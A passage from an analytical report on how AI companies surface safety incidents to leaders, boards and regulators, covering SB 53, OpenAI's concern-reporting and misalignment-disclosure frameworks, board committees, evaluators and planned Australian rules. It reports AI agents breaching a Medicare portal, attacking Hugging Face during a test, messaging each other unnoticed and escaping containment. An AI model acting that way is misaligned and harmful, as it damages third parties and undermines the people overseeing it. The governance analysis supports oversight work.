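Reports to a government may also do little to inform a company's own leaders. The legal department could send a report to California without telling the chief executive. Lawyers would probably tell a superior before reporting the company to a state agency, if only to protect themselves. But the fine for failing to report is at most $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so a lawyer might not think the chief executive needs to know. A company can easily solve this by requiring that the chief executive be sent a copy of every report by the same deadline.

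SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and they may be fined for failing to follow it. This gives them a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's conversion from a company under nonprofit control, argues that OpenAI did so in May 2026, when it published a framework for complying with SB 53 and the EU code. The group calls this framework a watered-down version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. For example, OpenAI commits in the older document to working with outsiders on tests, but says in the newer one only that it "may" seek their input.

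The group says the new framework also applies mostly to models that OpenAI has released. The Medicare breach and the attack on Hugging Face both involved models OpenAI was using internally. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it handles risks from internal use, so a regulator could press OpenAI on this point.

### OpenAI's channel for staff concerns

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, was in force before the incidents of that summer. It covers two kinds of report, which OpenAI handles quite differently:

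| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Fraud, harassment, deliberate violation of AI safety rules | Unsafe behaviour by a model, weak monitoring |
| First reply | Within two business days, if possible | No stated time |
| Further news | An update within 30 days, except in unusual circumstances | When the review ends |
| Who handles it | Investigators with no conflict of interest | The compliance team, with experts on the subject |
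| When it may go higher | The board's audit committee may hear of it if it is serious enough | It may go to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's safety committee, "as appropriate" |

An employee worried about an AI agent will usually fall under the right-hand column, which has fewer deadlines. The phrase "as appropriate" sets no threshold for escalation, so the compliance team has to judge what the board would want to know. One argument for this flexibility is that researchers often disagree about safety, and a board committee that received every disagreement would soon stop reading them.

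The compliance team is supposed to check whether the right people are making a decision with enough information. This is a sensible check, but it would not have helped the two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives about unmonitored tests, because the executives had the information and went ahead. To make a difference, the team would have had to bypass the executives and take the matter to the board.

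Soon after the policy appeared, AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, reviewed it in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI calls the policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company's and finds that OpenAI fully or partly followed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But the policy doesn't explicitly commit OpenAI to SB 53's monthly updates or its quarterly reports to officers and directors. It also lacks a separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders.

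OpenAI may do all of this anyway, and the law applies whether or not the policy mentions it. But an employee who reads only the policy won't learn that directors must see what she discloses, and she may keep quiet because she expects nothing to change.

AIWI advises employees to see an independent lawyer before they raise a serious concern internally. It cites research in which people who reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. The figure doesn't show that internal reporting is especially risky. If 95% of whistleblowers go to their employer first, they will make up about 95% of the cases even if outside reporting is just as risky. Still, employees who follow the advice will take longer to raise concerns.

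From 2027, California's Attorney General will publish yearly figures on the reports that the state receives from AI companies' staff. Like error counts in hospitals, these figures will be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that companies are safe, that staff are afraid to report, or that concerns are being settled internally.

### OpenAI's fast and slow tracks

OpenAI introduced a second procedure on 16 September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It covers models that act against their instructions or safety limits, and is mainly meant to inform the public. It followed a dispute over an incident in which OpenAI's agents had written about 18,000 posts on a disused German wiki. Reuters found that OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks without making it public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises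 a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI replied that it had not counted the episode as a security incident, as The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports.

Any employee can now report a case, and the report goes to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. As a by-product, the procedure informs at least some people near the top. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

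- If a case needs little further work, OpenAI aims to publish it within 6 business days.
- If it needs a minor investigation, the target is 12 business days.
- Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify another organisation, go on a "slow track" with no fixed deadline.

The cases that matter most to outsiders thus have the loosest timetable. The six reports OpenAI published with the framework did not include the Medicare breach, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* attributes the breach's absence to the slow track, under which OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible".

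Publishing a weakness before its owner has fixed it helps attackers, so there is good reason to keep such a case from the public for a while. That does not justify delay in telling the owner, still less OpenAI's chief executive. A better rule would set separate deadlines. The chief executive might be told within a day of the first credible sign, the affected organisation within two days, and the public once the weakness is fixed.

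Anthropic's procedure has been narrower in scope but stricter about what must reach the board. Under the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in October 2024, staff could anonymously report violations of the policy to a designated officer. That officer had to update the board regularly on substantial cases, and staff could take complaints about the officer directly to board members. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The older procedure covered only violations of the policy, so an agent could do something the company's leaders would badly want to know about without triggering it.

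### Board committees, auditors and embedded evaluators

A board can also appoint people to find things out. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company, can delay or stop a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other releases. His testimony is evidence that a committee can obtain information and use it.

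The committee's main opportunity comes just before a release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI staff had noticed agents exchanging messages as early as May without seeing why it mattered, and that nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about earlier failures to contain agents. The committee's members work part-time, and the group found no public sign that it has its own staff. If it has none, it depends on the company's managers for information, as Wells Fargo's Risk Committee did when it received an incomplete count of dismissals.

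A White House accord of 29 September asks more companies to set up internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). President Trump signed it with the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, but it may have some indirect legal effect. A shareholder in a Delaware company could cite it as evidence that directors knew what oversight they ought to have. If a company agreed to create a board committee and never did, its directors would find it hard to claim they had acted in good faith.

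An external auditor's usefulness is limited by the records the company keeps and the questions the auditor is hired to answer. Barings's auditors recommended the right change, but its managers did not make it. The accord would help leadership more if auditors reported to the board committee without going through management first.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies as the first of three steps towards slower development. Anthropic committed to this step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. These evaluators would be close enough to the daily work to notice a test running without monitoring, which a yearly audit would probably miss. They would also risk less than an employee would by reporting something that embarrasses the employee's boss.

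Evaluators might still have something to lose. If a company can end the arrangement whenever it likes, they have a reason to stay on good terms with the managers they observe. Over the years, they may also come to share those managers' view of what is normal. Tirole's model supports rotating evaluators. Their contracts should also let them contact the board, and perhaps a regulator, without asking permission. A promise to admit evaluators does not settle whether they will be rotated or have this right.

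### Australia's planned rules

Australia is considering compulsory reporting. After the Medicare breach, it set up a taskforce led by the Prime Minister's department to examine how the government responds to incidents involving AI. Tom's Hardware reported that the taskforce's findings would inform planned legislation on AI standards. According to Bot Mutiny, the government has since published recommendations from its review of the breach, including one on compulsory reporting. Știrile ProTV reports that the Prime Minister also wants criminal penalties for AI companies that break the rules.

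Heavy penalties could make companies take a reporting duty more seriously than a fine of $1 million would. They could also make an engineer hesitate to record that an agent has broken into a server, since the note might be used as evidence against her or her employer. Australia could follow the American scheme for pilots and be lenient about incidents that a company reports promptly, while punishing concealment severely.

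The law also has to specify who in government receives the report. A legal deadline for OpenAI would not have affected how soon Services Australia opened the email. Staff would have opened it sooner if it had gone to a single address that was monitored at all hours.

The starting point for the deadline matters even more. If a company had to report within three days of discovering a breach, it would have had to tell Australia about this one by 15 August, 26 days earlier than Australia heard. The agent had entered the portal eight weeks before that. To shorten those eight weeks, the law would have to require companies to monitor their agents or search their records regularly, and inspectors would have to judge whether a search that found nothing had been good enough.
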